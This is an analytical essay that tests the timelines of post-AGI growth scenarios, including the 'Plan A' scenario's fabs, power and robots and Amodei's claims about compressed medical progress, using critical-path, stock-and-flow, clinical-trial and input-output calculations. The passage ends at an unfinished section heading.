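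Shanghai saved time without dropping its inspections. The district set up a special group in July 2019 to inspect the buildings as crews finished them, and Tesla received its first acceptance certificate within three days of applying, according to Global Times' *Tesla's Gigafactory in Shanghai receives first comprehensive acceptance certificate* (2019). Tesla still needed a manufacturing licence before it could sell cars. The inspectors may have been less thorough than usual, but the district could have saved this time just by reducing the wait for an inspection.

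The air permits missing at Colossus would have let a regulator check the turbines' expected emissions and demand cleaner equipment. The plaintiffs' lawyers calculate, in Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*, that the 27 turbines in the lawsuit could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, half a mile from people's homes. The data centre could operate without the permits because the risk fell on its neighbours. Grid studies also protect other people, since a badly connected plant can cut off power to customers who have nothing to do with it.

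Even a builder who cares only about speed shouldn't skip every test. Suppose a test takes two months and a fault it would have caught takes twelve months to repair. Skipping the test saves time on average only if the chance of such a fault is below one in six. If robots are building a hundred copies of the same factory, the case for testing the first one is stronger, because a design fault will be in all of them.

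A more defensible fast case would remove the time applications spend waiting for officials but keep the time the tests take. For a car factory, this would add perhaps a few weeks to Binder's figures, but for a new drug, which is tested through trials, it could add years.

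## Checking a whole chain of construction steps

xAI filled an empty building with working computers in 122 days, but only because other companies had already made the chips. Most post-AGI scenarios need several industries to expand at once, each waiting for products from the others, so a scenario can pass a test of every single step and still fail as a whole. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is a good one to test because it gives figures for both robots and processors. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, and output still roughly doubles every year.

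### What Plan A needs by 2032

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, explains the fast growth in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. An AI as good as a top human expert is in effect an extra worker, and the number of these workers can grow as fast as factories make chips and robots, perhaps doubling once or twice a year. At first they are few and can do only desk jobs. Once robots let them do physical jobs too, and they outnumber people, the whole economy grows about as fast as their number does.

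A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes a footnote in which world GDP grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or 7.6 doublings in ten years. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* reports that American output grows by a little over 80% a year from 2033 to 2039, a 60-fold rise in seven years. The reviewer instead expects growth of 30% to 60% a year, which would raise output 6-fold to 27-fold over the same seven years.

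The scenario limits the United States to 80 million robots and processors equivalent to 5 billion H100s in 2032. A permit for one robot costs around $200,000, because buyers want more robots than the limit allows. The scenario therefore assumes that industry could grow more than fourfold a year if governments let it, and that power plants, fabs and gear makers can expand at least fast enough to reach the limit.

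Even sympathetic readers doubt the economics. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls the projections "overly optimistic, but not crazy" and thinks the plan would still make sense with much slower growth. hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, wishes the team had explained its robot forecasts in more detail. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, is less sympathetic and thinks the economic argument "isn't great" even for people who accept the technology.

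Another reader objected that the growth rests on several interdependent assumptions. Investors have to keep paying for data centres until AI earns enough to justify them. Grid connections, power plants, memory, packaging and fab equipment must not delay computing for years. Robots have to become reliable enough to build and run mines, fabs and power plants. These assumptions are partly circular, because the scenario relies on fast robot construction to supply the computing that produces better AI.

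The team replied that an investment collapse is possible but unlikely, since AI companies seem close to automating much office work. It agreed that the physical bottlenecks are real, but didn't think they would prevent the scenario's growth rates. It also expected capable robots to arrive soon after AI that can do AI research. A commenter with long experience of factories doubted that robots would follow so quickly, because even folding sheet metal is very hard for machine learning. The commenter thought factories that build themselves would take years to get running, even on the most aggressive assumptions.

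How much a bottleneck limits construction depends on quantities, and neither side gave any in the exchange. Few calculations of this kind have been published. Epoch AI could think of only one public study that works through an engineering design with explicit assumptions about AI, Binder's on solar power. But a reader can work out a good deal with two standard tools, one for time and one for amounts.

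### The longest path sets the date

The critical-path method finds the earliest date a project can finish. Engineers at the chemical company DuPont and the computer maker Remington Rand developed it in the late 1950s. The planner lists every step, how long it takes and which other steps have to finish first. The chain of dependent steps that takes the longest is the critical path, and a delay to any step on it delays the project. Every other step has some slack, which is how long it can slip without delaying the project.

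Suppose a company decides to add AI computation by building a new fab, power plant and data centre. The durations here are illustrative.

| Step | Months | Has to wait for | Earliest finish | Latest finish | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fab shell | 18 | Nothing | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Chipmaking tools, ordered at the start | 15 | Nothing | 15 | 18 | 3 |
| Tool installation | 9 | Shell and tools | 27 | 27 | 0 |
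| Raising the yield | 12 | Tool installation | 39 | 39 | 0 |
| Wafers and packaging | 5 | Yield | 44 | 44 | 0 |
| Power plant | 24 | Nothing | 24 | 44 | 20 |
| Data-centre building | 18 | Nothing | 18 | 44 | 26 |
| Server installation | 2 | Processors, power and building | 46 | 46 | 0 |

The planner fills in the "earliest finish" column from the top. Each step starts once all the steps it depends on are done. The planner fills in the "latest finish" column by working backwards from month 46. A step's slack is its latest finish minus its earliest finish.

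The chip path takes 18 + 9 + 12 + 5 + 2 = 46 months. The power path takes 24 + 2 = 26 months, so the power plant could open 20 months late without delaying the project. For the same reason, robots that built the power plant in six months instead of 24 would not make the project finish any sooner.

If robot crews put up the fab shell in six months instead of 18, the project would take 43 months, only three fewer than before, because installation would still have to wait for the tools, which arrive in month 15. The tools would then be on the critical path, and the shell would have nine months of slack. By contrast, if AI cut the yield step from 12 months to four, the project would finish the full eight months sooner, because no other step runs alongside it.

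Replacing the invented durations with ones from real projects changes which path is critical:

| Version | Chip path, months | Power path, months | Project, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative durations | 46 | 26 | 46 |
| Fab as fast as TSMC's in Tainan (27 months to volume production) | 34 | 26 | 34 |
| Robot-built shell and a process copied from another fab | 21–29 | 26 | 26–29 |
| Illustrative fab, but a power plant that waits five years for the American grid | 46 | 62 | 62 |

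People who disagree about whether chips or power will limit AI may be thinking of different rows. With xAI's mobile turbines, the power path would shrink to a few months, and chips would be on the critical path in every row.

If Plan A's building programme starts in January 2029, when the next American president takes office, the first processors from a new fab would be running in November 2032 with the illustrative durations, or in November 2031 at the Tainan pace. Nearly all of the 5 billion would therefore have to come from fabs that already existed or were under construction when the programme began.

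That is less damaging than it sounds, because chipmakers are already expanding without waiting for AGI. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the United States has half of the world's total in 2032, the total has to grow 500-fold in seven years, or about 2.4-fold a year. If printing capacity grows by 31% a year and computation per wafer doubles or triples every two years, the total grows 75-fold to 310-fold. Moving wafers from phones and laptops to AI would have to supply the remaining factor of 1.6 to 6.7, and it can supply about five at most. The chips are therefore just about feasible on optimistic but not absurd numbers, if memory and packaging keep up.

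Money is unlikely to be the obstacle for fabs. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* calculates that one year of Nvidia's revenue almost matched what the five largest makers of chipmaking equipment spent on research and capital over 25 years. A rich customer could pay for ten fabs at once, but they would open no sooner than a single fab would, and later if they competed for the same tools.

### Counting what exists and what gets added

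The critical path gives the date of the first delivery but not the amount. For amounts, the tool is a stock-and-flow account, which works like a bank statement:

stock at the end of the year = stock at the start + output during the year − losses during the year

Suppose a scenario has factories making 0.2 million robots in the first year, 2 million in the second and 10 million in the third, but describes 100 million robots in use at the end of the third year. Even if no robot ever breaks, there can be only 0.2 + 2 + 10 = 12.2 million. The described total is about eight times too high, although each yearly production figure may be achievable.

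It may not be off by much time, though. If output quadruples in each of the next two years, to 40 million and then 160 million, the total passes 100 million about four months into the fifth year. If output stays at 10 million a year, the total takes nearly nine more years to reach 100 million.

A similar mistake is to confuse a year's output with the production rate at the end of the year. If robot production quadruples during a year to a rate of 10 million a year, factories make only about 5.4 million robots that year.

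Wear has little effect while a stock is growing quickly. If a fifth of the robots in service at the start of each year wear out during that year, the 12.2 million falls to 11.7 million. The effect is much larger when output is constant, because the stock stops growing once annual losses equal annual output. With a steady 10 million robots a year and 20% wear, the limit is 10 / 0.2 = 50 million robots, so that scenario would never reach 100 million.

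Processors also wear out. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's plan thinks most of them break after about five years of use. When production quadruples every year, replacing five-year-old processors takes about a thousandth of each year's output. If Plan A's governments froze the total at 5 billion H100-equivalents, fabs would have to make about a billion a year to maintain it.

The same account helps in checking the scenario's 80 million American robots. If that is the number in existence and output has quadrupled every year, about 60 million were built in 2032, 15 million in 2031 and a little under 4 million in 2030. Denain and Rivière think that 5 to 10 million humanoids a year worldwide is plausible by the end of 2030, so the 2030 figure is not a problem. The next two years are harder, because output has to quadruple twice from a base of millions, about as fast as American tank and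 synthetic rubber production grew in the Second World War. If the 80 million limit refers to yearly output instead, each year's figure rises by a third. If it includes delivery robots and simple arms as well as humanoids, it is much easier to reach.

Electricity looks like a worse problem than chips or robots. Computation per watt improved about 1.65-fold from Nvidia's A100 to the H100. If it improves by the same factor every two years, the processors in use in 2032 would do roughly ten times as much computation per watt as an H100, and 5 billion H100-equivalents would draw 700 GW. Total US electricity use now averages about 470 GW.

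Most of that demand would arrive at the last moment. If computation quadruples in 2032, AI's power demand has to rise from about 225 to 700 GW within the year. Even if computation grows more steadily, by a factor of 2.4, demand rises by about 325 GW. By comparison, the IEA expects all of the world's new renewables to add around 114 GW of average output a year. As hardlyworking1 describes, the scenario also puts America's new data centres in Mongolia so that China could seize or destroy them if the deal collapsed. Mongolia has only a couple of gigawatts of power plants today, so almost all the plants and power lines would have to be new.

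In the single-project example, the power plant had 20 months of slack. At Plan A's scale, power is the hardest part, because builders need hundreds of large plants in the same year and suppliers can't make enough turbines, solar panels and transformers. Much better chips could still make the date feasible, since each further doubling of computation per watt halves the power needed. Without them, the claim that bottlenecks won't prevent the buildout is hard to accept for electricity in 2032.

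### Spending the same input twice

A scenario can also fail because several steps need the same supplies, even if each step passes when checked alone. Suppose transformer makers can supply 100 large units a year, and a scenario's data centres need 60, its robot factories 50 and its steelworks 40. The supply would cover any one of these industries, but together they need 150. If the makers divide the transformers in proportion to the orders, each industry gets two-thirds of what it planned.

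The check for a shared input, such as steel, electricity, land, skilled workers or robots, is to multiply the amount needed per unit by the number of units for each use, add the results and compare the total with supply. A robot helping to build a power plant can't assemble other robots at the same time, so a scenario that counts its whole robot workforce in both places has counted it twice.

Anyone combining results from different studies can easily count the same power twice. Binder's first doubling of American electricity adds about 470 GW over four years, mainly to run factories. Plan A's processors would need 700 GW. Anyone who cites Binder's result as evidence that Plan A would have enough power has to explain what else would power the factories.

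The most important shared input may be the output of machine-making industries. According to *The AI industrial explosion part 2 transition dynamics*, the sequel to Binder's study, these industries are only a small part of current US production, and their small size is what holds back growth after full automation. Machine makers can sell a new machine to a power-plant supplier or a robot factory, or they can use it to expand their own production, which delays both customers but lets the machine makers supply more later. This is largely why energy production takes about four years to double the first time and half as long the second, after the machine-making industries have grown.

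Plan A is faster than this. AI matches top experts only in the mid-2030s, yet American output is already growing by over 80% a year in 2033. Desk work could explain some of the difference, because AI can expand it without a matching increase in steel. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander mentions an economics supplement that defends even triple-digit growth. But desk work can't account for the 80 million robots, which need the same machine makers as the power plants.

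### When the two tools mislead

Both tools calculate exact figures from estimates that may be wrong. Suppose each of the five steps on the chip path typically finishes four months earlier or later than estimated. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the whole path is typically off by about nine months. If they share a cause, such as a shortage of people who can install equipment, they all go in the same direction, and the path is off by 20 months.

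Steps can also be more likely to finish on time when their delays share a cause. Server installation needs processors, power and a building. If each has an 80% chance of being ready on time and the delays are unrelated, there is a 51% chance that all three are ready on time. If anything that delays one also delays the other two, the chance is 80%.

A critic who lists ten of Plan A's assumptions and multiplies their probabilities will nearly always get a tiny number. Each probability should assume that the earlier conditions have come true. Capable robots are much more likely in a world where AI has automated AI research than in general, so the team's reply is right to connect the two. But the connection also means that if AI progress stalls, the robots, the investment and the new fabs will probably all be late.

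A critical path also can't contain a loop, because a step that depends on itself can never start. If robots have to build the fabs that make the chips that run the robots, the planner has to split the loop into rounds. People complete the first round with existing chips and machines, at roughly today's speeds, and the robots can speed up only the later rounds. A scenario that applies robot speeds to the first round, which is the slowest, underestimates the total construction time.

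Builders can bypass some steps. Mobile turbines replaced a grid connection in Memphis, and a chipmaker that switches existing wafer production to AI chips doesn't need a new fab. Most substitutes have their own limits, such as how much wafer production is left to switch.

Parallel work may also save time, but only where the steps don't depend on one another. A hundred crews can build a hundred data centres in the time one crew takes to build one. Raising a fab's yield can't be sped up this way, because each round of tests depends on the last. A 12-month yield step has room for four three-month rounds. AI might need only two, but it would still have to run them one after the other.

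### A procedure for any scenario

1. Write down the quantity, the place and the date, and decide whether the quantity is an amount in existence or a year's output.
2. Find the real starting date. Some builders will have started before AGI arrives, and others can't start until it does.
3. List everything that has to be working on the final day, and trace each item back to something that exists now. Split any loops into rounds.
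4. Give each step a duration from a real project and add up every path. If the longest path is too long, the date fails unless the steps on that path can go faster.
5. Build up each stock year by year from output, and subtract wear. Check how much of the total arrives in the final year.
6. Add up all the uses of every shared input, including the robots, and compare the total with supply in the same year.
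7. Repeat the failed steps with generous numbers and look for substitutes. If the date still fails, work out which single assumption would have to change to save it, and by how much.

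## A century of medical progress in ten years

Drug development also has a critical path, but its slowest steps take place inside patients' bodies. Amodei nevertheless expects AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. This progress would include cutting cancer deaths and new cases by 95% or more, preventing Alzheimer's disease, curing most mental illness and extending the human lifespan to about 150 years.

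The ten years start when "powerful AI" exists, by which Amodei means millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and can direct laboratory robots or human technicians. Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology. Very few researchers make these discoveries, often years after they became possible. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene-editing tool. Adding many brilliant researchers might therefore raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold.

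Amodei also lists factors that limit how much intelligence can speed up progress: the pace of the physical world, missing data, the complexity of living things, human constraints such as clinical trial law, and the laws of physics. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. For these reasons, Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in a single year.

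Later versions of the claim are less careful. In September 2026, Amodei still made it conditional on researchers applying AI at every stage of biomedical research and development, according to 新浪网's *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026). *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by November he was telling investors that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. That decade is counted from the present rather than from the arrival of powerful AI. In the original essay, Amodei also expected only better treatment for heart disease, allowed that some rare cancers might persist, and warned that existing Alzheimer's damage may be very hard to reverse.

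Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called the ten-year timeline impossible for cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness. Shrivastav's *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* reports that drug company executives say AI can't bypass development, trials and approval. Neither objection includes a number, so it helps to work out how long those steps have to take.

The target of cutting cancer death rates by 95% would take more than a century of progress at the current rate. Amodei points out that these rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace, they would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, which would eliminate most cancer deaths, as he says, but a 95% fall would take 148 years.

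### From target to approval

Drug developers usually start with a target, a molecule in the body that the drug should block or activate. They design a compound, test it in cells and animals, and then test it in people in three phases. The whole process can take up to 15 years (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). The figures below for the three phases come from AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, which credits them to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The other durations are rough estimates.

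| Step | Time now | Share that pass | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target, designing a molecule | 3–6 years | | Thinking, laboratory work |
| Safety tests in animals | 1–2 years | | Laboratory work, waiting for biology |
| Phase 1: safety and dose, 20–100 people | Several months | 70% | Waiting for biology |
| Phase 2: signs of benefit, up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | 33% | Recruitment, waiting for biology |
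| Phase 3: comparison with alternatives, 300–3,000 patients | 1–4 years | 25–30% | Recruitment, waiting for biology |
| FDA decision | 6–12 months | Most | Review |

Multiplied together, the pass rates imply that only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. Industry surveys give a higher pass rate for phase 3 and a lower one for phase 1, but the overall rate is about the same.

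If AI chose drug targets so well that the pass rates in phases 2 and 3 doubled, about a quarter of drugs would get through trials. Companies would get four times as many drugs from the same number of phase 1 trials. None of those drugs would arrive sooner, although fewer diseases would need a second or third attempt at a treatment.

AI could shrink the thinking time to almost nothing, and much of the recruitment and review time is institutional, like the permits for a factory. But trials would still have to wait for a drug's effects to appear. That wait is short for some diseases, such as psoriasis, where trials usually take their main measurement after 16 weeks. But a drug that people take for years can do harm slowly, and international guidelines for such drugs call for at least 100 patients who have taken them for a full year. Amodei suggests that a drug that works really well could take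 about one year from start to finish, which looks close to the minimum even for a disease that responds quickly.

### AI-designed drugs so far

As of October 2026, no drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. The FDA should decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). In a direct comparison with Sotyktu, an existing drug that works the same way, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients by week 16, against 14% for Sotyktu. In its earlier phase 3 trials, Takeda reports serious adverse events in 3.0% of zasocitinib patients over 16 weeks, against less than 1% on a placebo. The company describes the drug as generally well tolerated.

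Zasocitinib's status as an AI drug is debatable because Nimbus, which discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. Rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is a clearer case because its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to pick the target and to design the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that going from target to preclinical candidate took about 18 months, and describes a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people.

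*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the next trial, in which 71 patients took either the drug, on one of three dosing schedules, or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured how much air patients could force out after a deep breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that this amount rose by 98 millilitres in patients who took the highest daily dose all at once and fell by 20 in the placebo group. The result is encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 people, so chance could explain much of the difference.

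Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first patient in its phase 3 trial in September. The company had spent a year and a half designing the molecule before naming it as its candidate in early 2021, and it took another five and a half years to reach phase 3. Even an instant design would have saved less than a quarter of the total time. But patients in the earlier trial took the drug for only 12 weeks, so most of the five and a half years went on preparation, recruitment, analysis and fundraising, which AI could do a lot to speed up.

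Other AI drugs have failed, including Verge Genomics' treatment for the nerve disease ALS, which did not get beyond an early trial. Bilodeau notes that AI drugs have done better than other drugs in phase 1 but may not keep that advantage in later phases. That would make sense, because phase 1 mostly tests whether a molecule is safe and behaves as its designers intended. Later phases test whether acting on the drug's target helps patients, which depends on biology that nobody fully understands.

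### How many patients a trial needs

Many large trials count events, such as heart attacks or deaths, in a group that takes the drug and a group of equal size that doesn't. The number of events they need is roughly

events = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln HR)²

HR is the hazard ratio, the event rate with the drug divided by the rate without it. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power). If a drug cuts risk by 25%, HR is 0.75 and the trial needs about 380 events.

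If 2% of participants have an event each year, averaged over both groups, observing 380 events takes 380 / 0.02 = 19,000 person-years. Researchers could follow 19,000 people for one year or about 4,800 people for four. An AI that enrolled four times as many patients could save three years.

The required number of events depends heavily on how well the drug works:

| Cut in risk | Events needed | Person-years at 2% a year |
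|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,830 | 141,000 |
| 25% | 380 | 19,000 |
| 50% | 65 | 3,300 |
| 75% | 16 | 800 |

This supports one of Amodei's best arguments, that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, so researchers need huge trials to measure the benefit and weigh it against the side effects. They could test much more effective drugs in far smaller trials.

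Small trials miss rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, the true risk could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 (the 95% upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of patients). A preventive drug for healthy people must be shown to carry a lower risk than that, so it would need a larger trial even if it worked perfectly.

### When more patients don't help

Enrolling more people can shorten a trial only if the drug starts to act early. Suppose the same drug cuts risk by 25%, but only from the fourth year. During the first three years both groups would have events at the same rate, so even a trial with ten million people would show no benefit. To get 380 events in the fourth year, researchers must follow 19,000 people for all four years, which is four times the person-years of the original trial.

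The benefits of prevention often take years to appear. Amodei is especially excited about drugs that attack cancer in its earliest stages, but a tumour that a drug stops today might not have killed the patient for ten or twenty years.

The benefit of slowing ageing grows gradually, so a short trial needs far more people than a long one. An adult's risk of death doubles about every eight years. Suppose a drug immediately halves the pace of ageing in 65-year-olds, who have a 1.5% risk of dying within a year, so that their risk doubles every 16 years instead. After one year, the treated group would have about 2% fewer deaths, and researchers would need over 4 million people to detect the difference. After five years, it would have 11% fewer deaths, and about 27,000 people would be enough.

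A five-year trial of that size is feasible. It could show that a drug slows ageing, but not that anyone will live to 150, since the effect might fade or a late side effect might appear. Amodei concedes in a footnote that scientists might double the human lifespan within the 5 to 10 years without yet knowing they had done so.

### Ways to avoid the wait

Researchers can measure a surrogate endpoint, which changes earlier than the outcome they care about. In cancer trials, the usual surrogate is the time until the tumour grows. Gardner (2026) reported in *Summit shares rebound with frontline lung cancer data* that a new lung cancer drug, ivonescimab, delayed the disease for longer than the standard drug, Keytruda, when each was given with chemotherapy. It is still uncertain whether patients on ivonescimab live longer.

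Testing a treatment against a surrogate, an early measure used in place of the final outcome, can save many years if the surrogate predicts that outcome well. Regulators approved the first vaccine against the virus that causes cervical cancer in 2006 because it prevented precancerous changes in the cervix. Fourteen years passed before a large study confirmed, in 2020, that it also prevented the cancer itself. But relying on a surrogate that predicts the outcome poorly can kill people. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, which often preceded a fatal attack. A trial then found that patients on two of the drugs died more than twice as often as those on a placebo.

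To validate a surrogate, researchers must use completed trials to check that a treatment's effect on the early measurement predicts its effect on the final outcome. For well-studied diseases these trials already exist, and AI could analyse them in weeks. For a new kind of treatment, researchers have to run the first trial to the end. Amodei thinks that reliable measures of ageing may be the most important thing researchers need to extend lifespan. The five-year trial of 65-year-olds could help provide such a measure, but it would take half the decade.

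Vaccine researchers can also run human challenge trials, in which they deliberately infect volunteers. If half of the unvaccinated volunteers catch the disease, a trial of a vaccine that cuts the risk by 75% needs only about 50 volunteers and a few weeks. But the researchers first have to grow a pure strain, find a dose that infects people without making them very ill and, ideally, have an effective treatment ready. They have already done this for established models such as cholera, and the FDA approved a cholera vaccine in 2016 largely on challenge results. For a new germ, this preparation can take a year. British researchers infected their first COVID-19 volunteer in March 2021, three months after Britain began vaccinating the public. Challenge trials are no use for cancer or Alzheimer's, which nobody could ethically induce and which take decades to develop.

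Organ models are small pieces of living tissue that scientists grow from human cells. Before trusting one, scientists have to check that it distinguishes drugs that harmed patients from drugs that didn't. Records of past drugs already exist, so a check for liver damage, for example, might take only months. But a piece of liver that survives for a few weeks can't show how a drug affects the heart or what it does after ten years.

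Computer simulation could in principle model whole bodies over long periods. Amodei lists it among the more optimistic possibilities because it could reduce the number of trials a drug needs. It is also the hardest method to validate. An AI that correctly predicts the results of old trials may have had them in its training data, so a convincing test requires a series of correct predictions about trials that haven't finished. Those trials take perhaps one to four years for ordinary drugs and much longer for prevention. Until then, developers can use simulations to choose better candidates but not to replace phase 3 trials.

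### What the COVID-19 vaccines could not skip

The COVID-19 vaccines are the fastest large example. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and the American company Moderna settled its vaccine design within days. Its first volunteer was injected in March, and both Moderna and Pfizer began phase 3 trials in late July. The FDA authorised the two vaccines for emergency use in December, about nine months after Moderna's first injection.

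Most of the time saved in developing COVID-19 vaccines came from doing steps in parallel. Companies planned each phase before the previous one had finished, regulators read results as they came in, and manufacturers made millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, largely because governments had agreed to pay. Researchers had also already done most of the discovery work over many years of studying messenger RNA and related coronaviruses.

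The rapid development of Covid-19 vaccines did not shorten the time needed to observe their effects on the body. Pfizer's two doses were three weeks apart, and the FDA wanted half of the participants to have at least two months of follow-up after the second, because most serious vaccine reactions appear within about six weeks. Even if every volunteer had received the first dose on the same day, dosing and follow-up would have taken about 12 weeks. Pfizer's phase 3 trial took just under 20 weeks from its first injection to authorisation, so perfect recruitment and instant review would have saved only about two months.

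Amodei thinks regulators should arguably have approved the vaccines in about two months. That would have required a challenge trial that did not exist yet or a shorter safety check. Accepting more risk may well have been right with thousands of people dying every day, but that is a different argument from saying AI could speed up the trial.

Few drugs are tested in such favourable conditions. Covid-19 was spreading fast and the vaccine prevented about 95% of cases, so within four months Pfizer's trial of more than 43,000 people had recorded 170 cases, enough to show that the vaccine worked. A trial of a vaccine against a rarer disease would take much longer to record enough cases.

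### Many discoveries at once

Optimists can accept all these delays and still expect a great deal of progress in a decade. Amodei thinks many major discoveries, perhaps most, don't depend on one another, so AI could work on hundreds of them at once. Each might take years, but they would all arrive at about the same time.

In a simple model, each advance takes L years from first idea to approval, and AI starts ten times as many each year as people do now. For the first L years, only treatments already in development reach patients, at the normal pace. After T years, the total is L + 10(T − L) years' worth of normal progress.

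| Idea to approval (L) | Progress after 5 years | Progress after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 41 years' worth | 91 years' worth |
| 3 years | 23 | 73 |
| 5 years | 5 | 55 |
| 8 years | 5 | 28 |

With a tenfold increase, fifty years' worth of approvals could therefore fit into ten years if an average advance takes no more than about five and a half years. Fitting fifty years' worth into five, or a hundred into ten, would require no delay at all. But Amodei expects at least a tenfold increase, and a twentyfold one would allow 105 years' worth of progress in a decade even with a five-year delay.

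The model assumes the advances are independent. If researchers need to see how one treatment performs in patients before they can design the next, a five-year delay allows only two rounds in ten years. Alzheimer's may need several rounds, since nobody knows exactly what causes it. *AI 2027*, which has cures for most diseases in 2029, leaves time for one round at most.

Trials would also need a lot of patients. The FDA approves about 50 new drugs a year. Approving ten times as many would require 5 to 6 million new volunteers a year, assuming present pass rates and 3,000 patients in each phase 3 programme. The world has enough people with diabetes or heart disease, but not enough with most rare conditions. Better pass rates and more effective drugs would reduce the number of volunteers needed.

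Fifty years' worth of drug approvals seems feasible in the decade after powerful AI for diseases in which a drug shows its effect within a year or so. This would require AI to improve the drugs themselves and governments to speed up trial recruitment and review. Scientists might also make the discoveries needed for prevention and ageing in that decade, but they could not finish testing many of them.

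### From approval to health

Even after approval, a drug improves health only if people use it. Amodei argues that medicine has an unusually good record of putting its inventions to use, because people generally use a drug once it exists. Jankowski (2025) disagrees in *Amodei skipped the deployment timeline* and thinks AI will speed up the science but not the deployment.

New treatments have a mixed record of reaching the people who could use them. Health workers gave billions of COVID-19 vaccine doses in the first year, yet at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received any. The psoriasis pill Sotyktu went on sale in 2022 with hopes of more than $1 billion in annual sales, but made $291 million in 2025, according to pharmaphorum. Effective, cheap pills for high blood pressure have existed for decades, but only about one in five adults with the condition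 worldwide has it under control. Many of them don't know they have it, can't see a doctor regularly or stop taking the pills. AI doctors could help with all three problems, though mostly for people who want the help.

Preventing Alzheimer's also wouldn't help people who already have it. Suppose a preventive drug is approved after six years, everyone at risk takes it immediately, and no new cases occur after that. If an eighth of patients die each year, nearly 60% of those who had the disease in year six would still be living with it in year ten. To eliminate Alzheimer's by then, scientists would also have to repair the damage, which Amodei describes as potentially very difficult.

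## An automated economy that doubles every year

Binder estimates that physical output could double roughly every year if AI and robots did every job and producers otherwise kept the methods of 2017. The pace would depend mostly on how quickly machines could build more machines.

The estimate gives a growth rate but doesn't predict when the economy will reach it. It assumes that industries are already in the best proportions for growth. Today's industries are not, so the economy would need several years to reach that rate.

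### What an input-output table records

An input-output table lists what each industry buys from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure.

Suppose an automated economy has only two industries, machine makers and power companies, and robots count as machines. The figures are in billions of dollars for one year.

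| Product | Used by machine makers | Used by power companies | Used by households | Added to the stock of machines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 2 | 15 | 0 | 3 | 20 |
| Electricity | 5 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 25 |

Each row shows where a product goes. The machines in the first two columns are parts and replacements for worn-out equipment. A second table would record what each industry owns. In this example, machine makers own $10 billion of machines and power companies own $100 billion, because making a dollar's worth of electricity takes much more equipment than making a dollar's worth of machines. Adding $3 billion a year to the total stock of $110 billion makes it grow by 2.7% a year.

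The technology would allow much faster growth if households used nothing. Suppose machine makers produced $100 billion of machines a year and power companies produced only the $25 billion of electricity that the machine makers need. With the same methods, machine makers would own $50 billion of machines and power companies $100 billion. Parts would take $10 billion of the yearly machine output and replacements $15 billion. The other $75 billion would add to the $150 billion stock of machines, so g is 0.5 and the economy doubles in about 17 months.

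### The fastest possible growth

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest steady growth rate for any number of industries. If every industry grows at the same rate, each product i has to satisfy

xᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ + Σⱼ dᵢⱼxⱼ + g Σⱼ bᵢⱼxⱼ + cᵢ

where Σⱼ means adding up over all industries j, and

- xᵢ is the yearly output of product i, in dollars, and xⱼ is the yearly output of industry j
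- aᵢⱼ is how many dollars of product i industry j uses up per dollar of its own output
- dᵢⱼ is how many dollars of product i it needs each year to replace worn-out equipment, per dollar of output
- bᵢⱼ is how many dollars of product i it has to own as equipment or buildings, per dollar of yearly output
- g is the growth rate
- cᵢ is what households consume.

Output equals materials plus replacements plus expansion plus consumption. The von Neumann growth rate is the g that solves all the equations when consumption is zero. With 398 products there are 398 equations and 398 unknowns, namely g and the relative sizes of the industries. A theorem about matrices guarantees that only one solution has a positive output for every industry. In the two-industry example, the equation for machines is 100 = 10 + 15 + 150g, which again gives g = 0.5.

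In the fastest-growing economy that *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes, machinery rises from 1.1% of American output to 17%, construction from under 5% to nearly 20%, and basic metals from 0.6% to almost 7%, while consumer goods and services mostly disappear.

### Binder's result

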